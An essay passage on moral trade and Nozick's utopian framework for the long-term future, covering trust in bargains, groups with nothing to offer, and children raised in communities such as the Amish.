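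The essay argues that trade is still the most likely way to reach a "mostly-great future". MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the essay, defines this as a future at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. The essay does not claim that we are likely to reach one. MacAskill estimates that a future in which humanity survives will on average be worth 5% to 10% as much as the best feasible one.

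### Keeping the bargain

Even willing traders need to trust each other, and Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust. *Factual trust* is confidence that the other person is doing what they promised. Victoria cannot watch everything Paul eats, but she could ask him to leave money with a third party that he would forfeit if she caught him eating meat. *Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other person would not have done it anyway. If Paul was about to give up meat for his health, Victoria gains nothing from the trade, and no contract can establish what he would otherwise have done. Ord thinks such trades work best between friends and over short periods.

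A market for moral favours could also encourage people to behave badly. Someone who has no objection to eating meat might eat more of it in the hope that Victoria will pay them to stop. Ord replies that people like Victoria would stop making such offers if the offers made things worse overall. That limits the damage, though it may take them a while to notice the problem.

Forethought expects advanced AI to solve much of the factual problem. Superintelligent systems could find worthwhile trades, negotiate them easily and enforce contracts that nobody could break. Such contracts would help group A, which would have one galaxy next to a neighbour with 999 and would otherwise have to rely on the neighbour's promise. Drexler hopes that technology could also give small owners purely defensive weapons strong enough to protect them. Both proposals assume that nobody controls the AI systems or the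 weapons on behalf of one side.

Someone also has to enforce the right to leave a community. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports an objection from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks Nozick's minimal state is badly suited to this. The state would have to collect taxes, which might destroy communities that produce little more than they need. It would also have to decide what counts as a real chance to leave, and each decision would involve it further in the communities' affairs. Kukathas prefers to have no state, but then a person whose community stopped them from leaving would have nobody to turn to for help.

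### People with nothing to offer

Suppose there is a third group, C, which controls no galaxies and would score 99 with one. A has 899 to spare, so it could satisfy C without lowering its own score. But C has nothing to trade for a galaxy, while B will offer A something for all 899. C therefore depends on somebody's generosity, even though it needs the fewest galaxies to be satisfied.

Trade starts from what people already have, so it can leave everyone better off and still leave C with almost nothing. Nozick's own theory would not help C much. He held that people may claim unowned things only if this does not leave others worse off, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he set the baseline low, roughly at how well off others would have been if nobody had owned those things. C could not have reached a galaxy by itself, so it would be hard to show that C was worse off because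 someone else claimed one.

Concentrated power makes this problem worse. If a handful of people control everything, most moral views will have no one to bargain for them. Voting does not always protect small groups either, because a majority can ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority. Forethought gives the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit even though the drugs are arguably not very harmful to society.

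Moorhouse and MacAskill propose giving easily satisfied views a share of resources that would be very small on a cosmic scale. They also think the timing matters, because people do not yet know what they would want after long reflection and so might agree now to a fair procedure that they would reject once they knew how it would affect them. People may also be easier to satisfy now. Someone who is not yet rich might gladly settle for health, comfort and security, but might demand much more after getting all three.

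Animals and people not yet born can't bargain, now or later, but others can bargain for them, as Victoria did for the animals Paul would have eaten. Forethought hopes that a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could similarly pay the majority to treat those minds well. The protection would last only as long as the minority could afford it, and a cruel majority could charge more.

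### Children raised in communities they did not choose

Nozick's framework relies on people choosing where to live, but children are born into communities that their parents chose. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* raises the case of isolated parents who grossly neglect their children's education. These children could grow up not knowing that other ways of life exist and unable to manage outside, so they would not be able to use their right to leave.

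The US Supreme Court faced a milder version of this question in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. The court accepted that two more years of high school would threaten the Amish way of life and that Amish children learned useful work at home. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the court should consider what the children wanted, since a child might hope to become a pianist or an astronaut.

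The Amish baptise people only once they are old enough to choose, usually in their late teens or early twenties, and most young people decide to join. Their decision is hard to interpret, like the praise from people who grew up with cochlear implants. They may have found a good way to live, or they may see little alternative because they have an eighth-grade education and all their friends and relatives are in the church. People who leave before baptism can usually keep in touch with their families, but those who leave afterwards may be shunned.

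Henry's town would raise a harder question about the children who grow up there. If his daughter is one of them, she will begin to age before she has seen much of the world outside. The town could give her a real choice by letting her visit the city at eighteen and take the injection if she wanted it, but it would then probably lose some of its children. If it lost too many, Henry would again be unable to live the life he wanted. The framework protects his right to found such a town, but it cannot guarantee that the next generation will want to live there.

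Unbreakable contracts would extend the same problem to everybody's descendants. If group A sold 899 galaxies for ever, its great-grandchildren might want them but would be bound by the sale. MacAskill includes explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open. For example, A and B could agree to renegotiate every thousand years. But B would then be less willing to build anything that took longer than that to finish, and A would have less to sell.
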